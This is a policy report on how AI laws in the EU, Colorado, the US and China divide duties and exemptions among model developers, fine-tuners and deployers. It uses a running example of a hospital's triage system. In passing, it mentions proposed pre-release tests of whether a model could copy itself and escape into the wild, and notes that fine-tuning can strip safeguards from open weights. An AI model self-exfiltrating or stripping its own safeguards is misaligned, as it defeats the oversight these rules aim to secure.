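# Who answers for an AI model: licensing, exemptions and duties for developers, fine-tuners and deployers

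## The companies in the chain and the kinds of exemption

Most AI products involve more than one company. One company trains a general-purpose model, a large program that can write, translate, answer questions and produce code. Another adapts the model to a particular job, and a third provides the result to staff or customers. When the product causes harm, or seems likely to, someone has to decide which company was responsible for which precautions. Since 2021, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have been writing rules to settle this, and nearly all of the rules exempt some companies. Small companies may have fewer duties than large ones, a company that adapts a model fewer than the one that trained it, and the maker of a photo sorter fewer than the maker of a tool for ranking job applicants.

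These releases from duty are called exemptions, and they have a legitimate purpose, since compliance takes money and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, warns that startups unable to undergo even a light audit might never launch their products. But every exemption leaves some systems outside the rule, and whether those systems are harmless depends on the exemption's criteria.

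### The roles

The original developer is the company that trains a model from scratch. It feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model to improve its outputs. These strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights file in practice has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

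A modifier changes a model that another company made. There are many modifiers because this costs a small fraction of what training from scratch costs. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) finds individuals, academics, startups and multinationals among them, and gives two rough measures of scale. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000, many of them apparently altered copies of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Neither number is an exact count of modifiers, since many of Microsoft's customers will have used the models unchanged.

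A deployer is a company or body that uses an AI system in its work or offers it to the public, and a user is the person who interacts with the system. EU law adds the term "provider" for whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Both original developers and modifiers can be providers.

One company can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. A duty on deployers can therefore apply to one of the richest AI companies as well as to a dentist's office with a booking bot.

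### Fine-tuning, distillation, scaffolding and FLOP

Fine-tuning is further training on new data, usually far less than the original developer used. For example, a company might continue training a general model on a large collection of radiology images. The weights change, so the result is a different model, though almost everything in it comes from the original developer's work. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards that the original developer trained in, sometimes unintentionally.

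In distillation, a company puts questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate its answers. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, it can copy abilities from a model whose weights never left its developer's machines. Distillation also makes it harder to say who built the student. The company that trains the student has not altered the teacher, so "modifier" fits it badly, yet much of the student's skill may come from the model of a company with which it has no dealings.

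Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a way to run code, and passes its outputs back to it so that it can work through a long task. It doesn't change the model's weights. An AI agent is a model with this kind of scaffolding. A system, the broader term, is a model together with all its surrounding software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

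The usual measure of the effort behind a model is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", its label for the most capable models. Several American laws and bills set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and call a company that has trained a model above it a frontier developer. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. It extrapolated the trend to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

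### Access through servers, or by download

How much control the original developer keeps depends on how it gives others access to the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and offer an app, or an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning this way. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses an arrangement in which the modifier contributes its data and knowledge of the field, while the original developer supplies the base model and the computers for the extra training, and charges for both. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log requests, refuse a customer, or fix a fault for everyone at once.

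The developer can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone may download, run and alter it. Open source is a stricter term that normally also covers training code and data and allows few limits on use. Open weights let institutions that could never afford to train a model build on one, let outside researchers examine it, and let a hospital run it without sending patient records to another company. But nobody can recall published weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which stops casual users but not determined ones, and a repaired version reaches only those who choose to install it. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026.

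### Companies A and B and hospital C

Suppose company A trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Company B downloads it and fine-tunes it on medical data with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 0.1 percent as much. Hospital C uses B's version to sort the patients in its emergency department by urgency. Real cases are similar. Williams and colleagues list Meditron, a medical model, among modified models, and they cite earlier research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

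A knows what data it used for the original training, what tests it ran and what safeguards it added. It has probably never heard of hospital C, and it cannot withdraw the model from B. B knows its own medical data and test results. Because it has the weights, B can study the model more closely than a customer fine-tuning through A's servers could, but it cannot see A's training data unless A publishes them. C's staff know the patients and the department. C can switch the system off or have a nurse check every ranking, but if the system ranks a patient with sepsis below one with a sprained wrist, C is unlikely to learn whether the fault began with A or with B.

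*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in general terms. It notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the model for the setting where harm happens. Users know best what they want from the model but may know nothing about its weaknesses. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) likewise notes that each company can generally see and control only the parts it manages. These arguments are based on the structure of the chain, not on a count of accidents. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from a modified model "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that the causal link may be hard to prove.

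In the example, the system may misjudge a patient, which is a harm from the use to which Hospital C puts it. A stranger may also get hold of B's version, with its weakened safeguards, and use the abilities that A trained into it to write malware, in which C has no part. A rule about medical software would not prevent the malware, and a rule about very large training runs would do little to protect the patient.

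### Licence, registration, reporting and liability

A licence is official permission that a company must get before it may train, release or use a model. The company applies, and the government checks the company or its model against criteria. Registration requires only that the company give the regulator information about the system, although a law may forbid the use of unregistered models. A duty to publish or report means telling the public about a model's design and performance, or telling an authority about accidents after release. These definitions come largely from *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), which treats audits as a further category. In an audit, an outside inspector checks that a system meets the rules, and lawmakers can attach one to any of these duties. Under liability rules, nobody files anything in advance, but an injured person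 can sue after the harm, and a court decides who pays.

The protection the public loses through an exemption depends on which of these duties it removes. If B needs no licence, no official examines its version before release. If B need not register, the authorities may not know that the version exists. If B is exempt from liability, the patient the model misjudged has one fewer company to sue, and the other companies can each blame B. Most exemptions from AI laws leave ordinary negligence law in place, and existing regulators keep their powers. In the United States, for instance, the Food and Drug Administration already oversees AI medical devices, regardless of who trained the model.

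### What an exemption can be tied to

Lawmakers usually set a threshold, a number above which heavier duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that advised the state's governor, sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on facts about the developer, the cost of development, the properties of the model, and its impact once in use. Laws and bills also treat systems differently depending on who built them and how the developer released them. An exemption is origin-based if it depends on who built the system, and risk-based if it depends on what the system can do or what people use it for.

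| Exemption tied to | Kind | Who might escape in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the system | Origin-based | B, where the law spares modifiers; A, where it spares foreign companies and A is one |
| Number of staff | Origin-based | B, and possibly A |
| Revenue or spending | In between, nearer to origin | B, and A if it earns or spends little enough |
| Training compute | In between, nearer to risk | B, where the law counts only the computing that B added |
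| Manner of release | Neither, strictly | A and B, where the law favours open weights |
| Measured capability | Risk-based | Any company whose model scores below the line |
| Use | Risk-based | Anyone whose use is off the list; not C, if the list includes emergency triage |

Staff numbers are a poor guide to danger, though they are easy to check and there is precedent for using them. American workplace-safety rules, for example, exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping. The California working group pointed out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a hugely influential model, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also have modest workforces by conventional measures. It added that a staff threshold would cover giant firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. In the example, a threshold could easily cover the hospital, with its thousands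 of nurses and porters, and miss B.

Capability and use are much closer to what lawmakers worry about, but developers learn about them later. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, but it can test what the model does only after building it. It learns how widely people rely on the model only after release, when open weights can no longer be recalled. It also matters who decides whether a rule applies. An earlier AI rule in New York left companies to judge for themselves whether it covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed, meaning that companies treated themselves as outside the rule.

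Training compute falls between origin and risk because it serves as both an estimate of danger and a filter on wealth. For a given type of model, it correlates strongly with ability, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The largest training runs also cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. The two measures mostly agree for companies that train from scratch, but not for company B, which owns a model with roughly the abilities that 3 × 10^26 FLOP can produce, on the budget of a 3 × 10^23 run. If a law adds up all the computing behind the weights, B's version totals 3.003 × 10^26 FLOP and is over every threshold now in use. If the law counts only B's contribution, B is more than thirty times below even the EU's threshold.

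*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways a company can reach frontier abilities while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using far more computing than usual when the model answers. None of the threshold regimes it surveys imposes a duty based on computing at the time of use. The California working group concluded that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as an inexpensive first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely.

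Revenue and spending are facts about a company, so they are closer to origin, but they also give some indication of risk. A company with large sales probably has many customers, so faults in its models affect more people, and one that spends heavily on AI research is probably working near the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives $1 billion a year in research spending as an example of a trigger, and lists sparing small companies as one advantage of a high enough figure. These measures are least informative about risk for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it while millions of people run copies.

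How a model is released affects its risk, since anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights more easily than from a model on a guarded server. That is a reason to give open models more duties, but the EU excuses them from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. The case for this exemption rests on the benefits of openness to research and competition, and on open developers' better record, on average, of disclosing how they build their models, not on the models being safer. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an open question whether open models should face stricter or lighter requirements, and who should answer when someone modifies one for harmful purposes.

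## Separate duties for providers and deployers, 2021 to 2026

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI regulation that borrowed its division of responsibility from the EU's rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules a manufacturer must show that a product is safe before selling it, and declares this with the CE mark. The buyer mostly has to follow the instructions. The proposal likewise put most of the duties on the provider and far fewer on the deployer, which it called the "user".

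How much work the law required depended on the system's risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview by its research service, describes categories from unacceptable to high to limited risk. A system was high-risk if it was a safety part of a product that already needed outside inspection, or if its intended purpose was on a list that included hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. The provider set the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

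This makes sense for a program that sorts job applications. The company that wrote the program knows what it is for, can test it once for all its customers, and can correct the design. An employer filling one vacancy can do very little of that. But the employer decides whether anyone looks at the rejected applications, so the proposal gave employers a few duties too, such as following the instructions, using suitable data and watching how the system performs.

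### Chatbots and the missing purpose

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in this sense, so it is hard to place on a list of particular uses. On a strict reading, the 2021 text gave the developer no high-risk duties, while a small company that built a hiring tool on top of the model would have to document training data it had never seen. The clause on changes of purpose applied only to systems that were already high-risk, so it did not cover a company that turned a harmless writing assistant into a hiring tool.

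Negotiators were already working on the problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the chatbot's success made it urgent. Six days after the release, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position that extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out all such uses in its instructions, in good faith. The Parliament's position of June 2023 instead placed duties on developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used.

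The December 2023 compromise was closer to the Parliament's position than to the Council's. It added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with duties that apply regardless of how the model is used, and kept the older scheme for systems. It also widened the clause on changes of purpose to cover general-purpose systems. A version of the Council's exemption remained in Article 25, which covers companies further down the value chain.

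### What each side owes

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to begin in stages. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, check the training and test data for errors and bias, and design the system to log its own operation and let a person oversee it. The provider must also write the technical documentation and instructions, run a quality-management system, and check the AI system against the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Providers can usually do this assessment themselves. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an outside inspector. AI in a medical device goes through whatever inspection the device itself requires. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

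Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system whose use is on the list as not high-risk if the provider itself concludes that the system poses no significant risk. Such self-exemptions can fail, as they did in New York, where companies quietly decided that an earlier rule did not cover them. The EU exemption is easier to check, because the provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in a public database, and authorities can demand the assessment.

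Deployers have fewer duties than providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a guide for companies, summarises them. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. They must also inform workers about its use in the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, generally have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using the system. The Act does not exempt deployers with few staff from these duties.

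### How a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 lists three events after which a distributor, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the whole of the provider's list:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
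- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk.

A modification is substantial only if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. A provider can therefore plan for local adjustments and assess them in advance, and a customer who makes them remains a deployer. This test does not consider how much compute the modification used, measured in FLOP, though the EU's separate rule for companies that modify general-purpose models does.

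After any of these events, the first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. The original Act stated this duty in general terms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made it more specific. Where relevant, the first provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

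The first provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

### Hospital C under the EU rules

In the earlier example, hospital C sorts emergency patients with company B's software, which is built on company A's open-weight model. The Act explicitly lists emergency triage as high-risk. If C buys B's product and uses it as supplied, B is the provider and C is the deployer. C must follow the manual, have a trained nurse who can overrule the ranking, keep the logs, and report it if the software ranks a patient with sepsis too low.

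A's position is less clear. B built the triage system, so B was its provider from the start and did not inherit the role through Article 25. The duty to help a successor concerns systems, and A published a model, so the duty does not obviously bind A. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company whose model is inside it to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On paper, A needs an agreement with every company that downloads its weights for a high-risk product, including companies it has never heard of. In practice, B will probably have to manage with whatever A published.

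Suppose C fine-tunes B's software on five years of its own triage records because its patients are older than those in B's data. If B's assessment allowed for this kind of local training, B remains the provider. If it did not, and the training changes the software enough to put its compliance in doubt, for example by altering its accuracy, C becomes the provider of its own version. C then needs a risk-management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and B has to give C the documents and test access needed to meet these requirements.

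The hardest case for C arises without B, when C's IT department connects a general chatbot to the admissions desk and instructs it to rank arriving patients. This use turns a chatbot that was not high-risk into a high-risk medical triage system, so C becomes its provider. If the chatbot company's terms clearly rule out high-risk uses, the company need not help, and C has the longest list of duties in the Act with almost no means of fulfilling them.

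That outcome is defensible, because a chatbot company can't prepare a safety file for every use a customer might invent, and a hospital that can't document its triage system shouldn't be running one. The hospital can buy from a supplier that permits medical use. The objection is that banning a use in the terms of service costs the chatbot company nothing, while it still collects the hospital's subscription and may be able to see in its logs what the hospital is doing. The clause clarifies who is legally at fault but doesn't make the forbidden use any less likely.

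It is also unclear whether a habit among staff can amount to a change of purpose under Article 25, for example if a few nurses start pasting symptoms into the chatbot without anyone at C deciding that they should. A 2025 document on the website of the Council of the EU listed guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain as still in preparation.

### The Digital Omnibus and the dates now in force

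The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. In its preamble, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards, which companies need in order to know what compliance involves, and on member states that had not set up their authorities. These are the main dates for systems:

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
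| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems for making realistic intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk because of a listed use, such as hiring or emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
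| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

As of December 2026, neither B nor C has any high-risk duties. Triage software is usually a medical device as well as a listed use. The Omnibus directs such a system to the medical-device inspection but does not expressly settle which of the two dates applies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not count on a further delay.

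A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers a type and model rather than each copy separately. If B sells its first copy in November 2027 and makes no significant change to the design, it can sell identical copies to private clinics in 2029 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though medical-device law would still apply.

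Raposo (2026), by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus amendments were mostly cosmetic and gave the EU more time without fixing this. She is largely right about the list of requirements, which the amendments left in place for most systems. Some manufacturers may get real relief later. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where duties can be reduced for products whose own safety laws already give equal protection, which may include medical devices.

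A provider's size affects how much paperwork it has and how large a fine it risks, but not whether the requirements apply. Small and medium-sized firms could already use simplified technical documentation. The Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", which Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) defines as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. For these companies, the maximum fine is now the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover. Deployers of any size used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

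The transparency duties already apply, and some organisations may not realise that they count as providers. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that any organisation that has developed a chatbot with its own branding is a provider for this purpose. If C offers patients a booking assistant under the hospital's name, C must make sure the assistant identifies itself as AI. C must also make sure the assistant's text carries a machine-readable mark, and will probably depend on the model's supplier for this.

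The new ban on intimate images divides responsibility more finely than the older rules do. A provider breaks it by selling a system meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Foreseeable misuse counts, but tricks to get around the safeguards count only if they require no significant technical modification. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system with the aim of making such images. Someone who retrains an open-weight image model to remove its safeguards therefore cannot easily blame the original developer, unless those safeguards were inadequate to begin with.

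### Colorado's version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts duties on companies that develop AI or offer products or services built with it. A business that only uses such a product for its own work is generally a user, with rights and few duties, whereas the EU would call it a deployer. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was closer to the EU's approach. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

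Unlike the EU, Colorado let some small deployers skip the risk-management programme and the impact assessment. To qualify, a deployer had to have fewer than 50 full-time employees, use the system as the developer intended, not train it on its own data, and pass the developer's own impact assessment on to consumers. The exemption therefore depended on what a deployer did with the system as well as on its size. A 30-person recruitment agency would lose it by fine-tuning a hiring tool on its own past hires, and the developer's assessment would then no longer describe the tool. Exempt deployers still owed the duty of care and had to notify people, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

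The law never took effect. When Polis signed it, he asked the legislature to revisit it, and lawmakers later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 during a lawsuit challenging the law. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law may have little effect at first. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a court order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period, and the detailed rules were still in draft in October.

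The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the self-reporting. Developers must tell deployers what a tool is for, where it falls short and, as far as they know, what kinds of data it was trained on. Deployers must give notice before using a tool that materially influences a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. On request, the deployer must also offer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with authority to overrule the result.

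A company that substantially changes a tool so that it falls under the law becomes a developer, much as in Article 25. But if the change alters the tool's intended use, the earlier developer no longer counts as one and has no duty to help its successor, because developers owe disclosures only to deployers. General chatbots are outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and their terms forbid that use. In discrimination cases, courts divide fault between developer and deployer, and the law voids contracts that shift one side's fault to the other.

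The act no longer exempts small deployers, as National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes, but it now has large exemptions by sector. Hospitals under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, are exempt from most of the act except in employment decisions, and so are contractors for the services they provide to those hospitals. Medical devices overseen by the Food and Drug Administration are also exempt. In Colorado, hospital C would therefore owe its triage patients little more than a general notice that it uses advanced technology, and B would probably owe nothing under the disclosure rules. Exempt devices at least still have a safety regulator, but a hospital's duty under HIPAA to keep records private does not address whether its software can recognise sepsis. A landlord with three employees who screens tenants with an AI score, by contrast, has to send notices and offer a review.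 EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from a privacy advocacy group, objects that many of the most likely users of these tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the act.

### For and against exempting small deployers

The argument for an exemption rests mostly on fixed costs. An impact assessment takes roughly as much work for a firm that hires four people a year as for one that hires four thousand. A small firm that uses a standard tool as instructed would largely repeat the developer's work, with less information. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the industry's wider warning that the 2024 law's requirements would drive technology companies out of the state. If compliance costs too much, small firms may give up useful tools or use them without telling anyone.

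But a faulty score harms a rejected applicant just as much when the landlord is small. Staff numbers are as poor a guide to harm among deployers as among developers, since a ten-person tenant-screening agency can judge more people in a month than a factory with a thousand workers hires in a decade. And if hundreds of small firms use the same tool and are all exempt from checking it, they can all repeat the same error while each sees too few cases to notice a pattern.

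The 2024 law never took effect, so neither side has results to cite. The objections are strongest against exemptions from notice and human review, because those duties cost a firm roughly in proportion to the number of people it judges and give a rejected applicant a way to discover an error. They are weaker against exemptions from formal assessments that repeat the developer's. Colorado's original exemption mostly followed this distinction, removing the assessments but keeping the notices. The 2026 rewrite removed the assessments for everyone, so the paperwork changed little for a 30-person firm, but a large employer that had been preparing to examine its hiring software every year no longer has to.

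## Licensing proposals in the United States and China's filing system, from 2023

Under the EU's rules, as under Colorado's first law, a company mostly assesses its own system, and an authority may look at the result later. Under a licensing system, an official has to agree before the company can go ahead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May 2023, and three more detailed proposals followed by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none of them. China has required something close to a licence for public chatbots and similar services since August 2023, and its regulator had accepted 1,245 services by the end of October 2026.

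### Altman's testimony, May 2023

Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compares AI with nuclear power. A federal commission has to license a reactor before anyone can build it, and Graham asks whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replies that OpenAI has been calling for this.

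When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specifics, Altman listed three reforms. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape into the wild. Independent experts would audit the results. Because the licence would cover the "effort" while the tests would come before release, it is unclear whether a company would have had to apply before it began training.

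Senator Jon Ossoff asked what threshold would trigger licensing. Altman said training compute was the easiest measure, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and the open-source community would work under a lighter framework below the threshold. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for the much more powerful systems he expected later and that existing models weren't capable enough to need it, so OpenAI's own products would have needed no licence in 2023.

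Altman's exemption sounds origin-based because he named the kinds of people he wanted to spare, but he preferred a risk-based test. The two approaches give the same result only while small companies have weak models. Marcus raised a case where they differ. A few weeks after OpenAI introduced plug-ins, which connect its chatbot to outside software, other developers built AutoGPT, a program that lets a model write code and use the internet. Its makers didn't need to train a model, so a compute threshold would not cover them. Marcus wanted an outside agency to look at the cybersecurity risks before anyone released such a product.

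Marcus modeled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to argue that its product's benefits outweighed the harms, qualified outsiders would review the argument, and a regulator could recall the product later. The review would apply to products that would reach a large number of people, and he gave a hundred million as an example.

Montgomery thought a licence might suit some tools but opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to apply "different rules for different risks" to particular uses, and she praised the EU for taking this approach. Senator Chris Coons answered that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. EU negotiators were dealing with this problem at the time, of how to regulate a tool that has no set purpose.

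### *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described what a licence might involve. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. It argued for regulating the model itself because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and abilities spread quickly from one developer to others.

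The paper describes three ways to get developers to follow safety standards: voluntary compliance, fines from an authority for breaking the rules, and government licences. Unlike a fine, which follows a violation, a licence can prevent a dangerous release. But Anderljung and colleagues considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other methods look inadequate, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger warranted.

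The paper proposed a licence for wide release and possibly another for development. The release licence would work much like drug approval, with the developer showing that its model met a set of safety standards. The paper gave three reasons for also licensing development. A model can be stolen or leaked before its release. Companies use new models internally and let paid testers try them, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. And a company may never release a model, instead using it to produce inventions to sell. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its weights against theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. The paper's precedents were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the US register of people who handle dangerous germs and toxins.

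The proposal exempts narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a program that designs poisons, because other laws can deal with them more directly. It also exempts general models that are well behind the frontier. But a general model counts as frontier AI if someone could fine-tune it to be severely dangerous in a narrow field. If company A trained an open-weight model and company B fine-tuned it on medical data, A would have to consider what companies like B might do with its weights. The paper also recommends a new risk assessment when people discover techniques that make a released model more capable. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise to put into law.

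### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the subcommittee where Altman had testified. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), they announced an outline for an AI law on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

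The text, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, combines Altman's approach with Montgomery's. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as face recognition. To get a licence, they would have to manage risks, test before release, control the quality of their data and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Deployers would have separate duties in high-risk situations, including telling people when AI helped make a decision about them and letting them ask for human review. People harmed by AI could sue its makers.

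The outline contains no exemption for small companies, open-weight developers or modifiers, but it is too short to show whether its sponsors meant to cover these groups. It doesn't specify whether fine-tuning GPT-4 counts as developing a model. It also makes the developer's duty depend on how others use the model. If hospital C's triage is a high-risk situation, A might need a licence because of C's use, even though A has never dealt with C.

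*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, endorsed licences for models like GPT-4. In response to the same framework, CSET said lawmakers would first have to define its key elements. These definitions matter because GPT-4 was among the strongest models in the world in 2023, but a law that named it as the standard would cover many ordinary products by 2026.

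### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024

Members of Congress introduced a much more exact bill on 19 December 2024. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and bills, gives the text and lists the bill as defunct. The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, available to users in the United States, and either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear materials or cyber operations.

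The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to protect their weights and follow government standards for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its faults. Before release, they would have had to test the model with an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days. It could prohibit the release if it found that the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that the developer hadn't reduced enough. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

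The bill gave the office a power closer to a veto than to licensing. It required a test and a notice from everyone, but it let the office choose which models to review, and it punished releasing a model only if the release had been prohibited. It left the timing of each step to later regulations.

The proposal had no exemption for small companies, universities or foreign developers. It treated publishing a model's weights as deployment, and its definition of a developer included any person who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. Company B's own training run was far below the threshold, but B would have been fine-tuning a covered model because A's model was above it. Before selling to hospital C, B would have had to run the government's evaluation and submit the results, as A had. A student who fine-tuned A's weights for a weekend project and posted the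 result online would have had the same duties.

If C had fine-tuned the software to suit older patients in its own emergency department and kept it there, C would also have become a developer. It would have had to meet the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards but not the evaluation and notice requirements, because a model that stays in its developer's custody isn't deployed. A company that added tools to the model without further training, as AutoGPT did, would probably have had no duties under the bill. The bill's list of verbs doesn't include scaffolding, though a court might have read "creates" broadly enough to cover it.

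### The case against licences, and the replies

Licences tend to protect the companies that already have them. The fixed cost of paperwork is a heavier burden for new rivals and small deployers than for OpenAI, and a new rival also has to wait for a decision before it can earn anything. Regulators may also come to depend on the industry for their knowledge. At the 2023 hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the proposed agency. Altman said he loved his current job and that OpenAI would be happy to recommend people.

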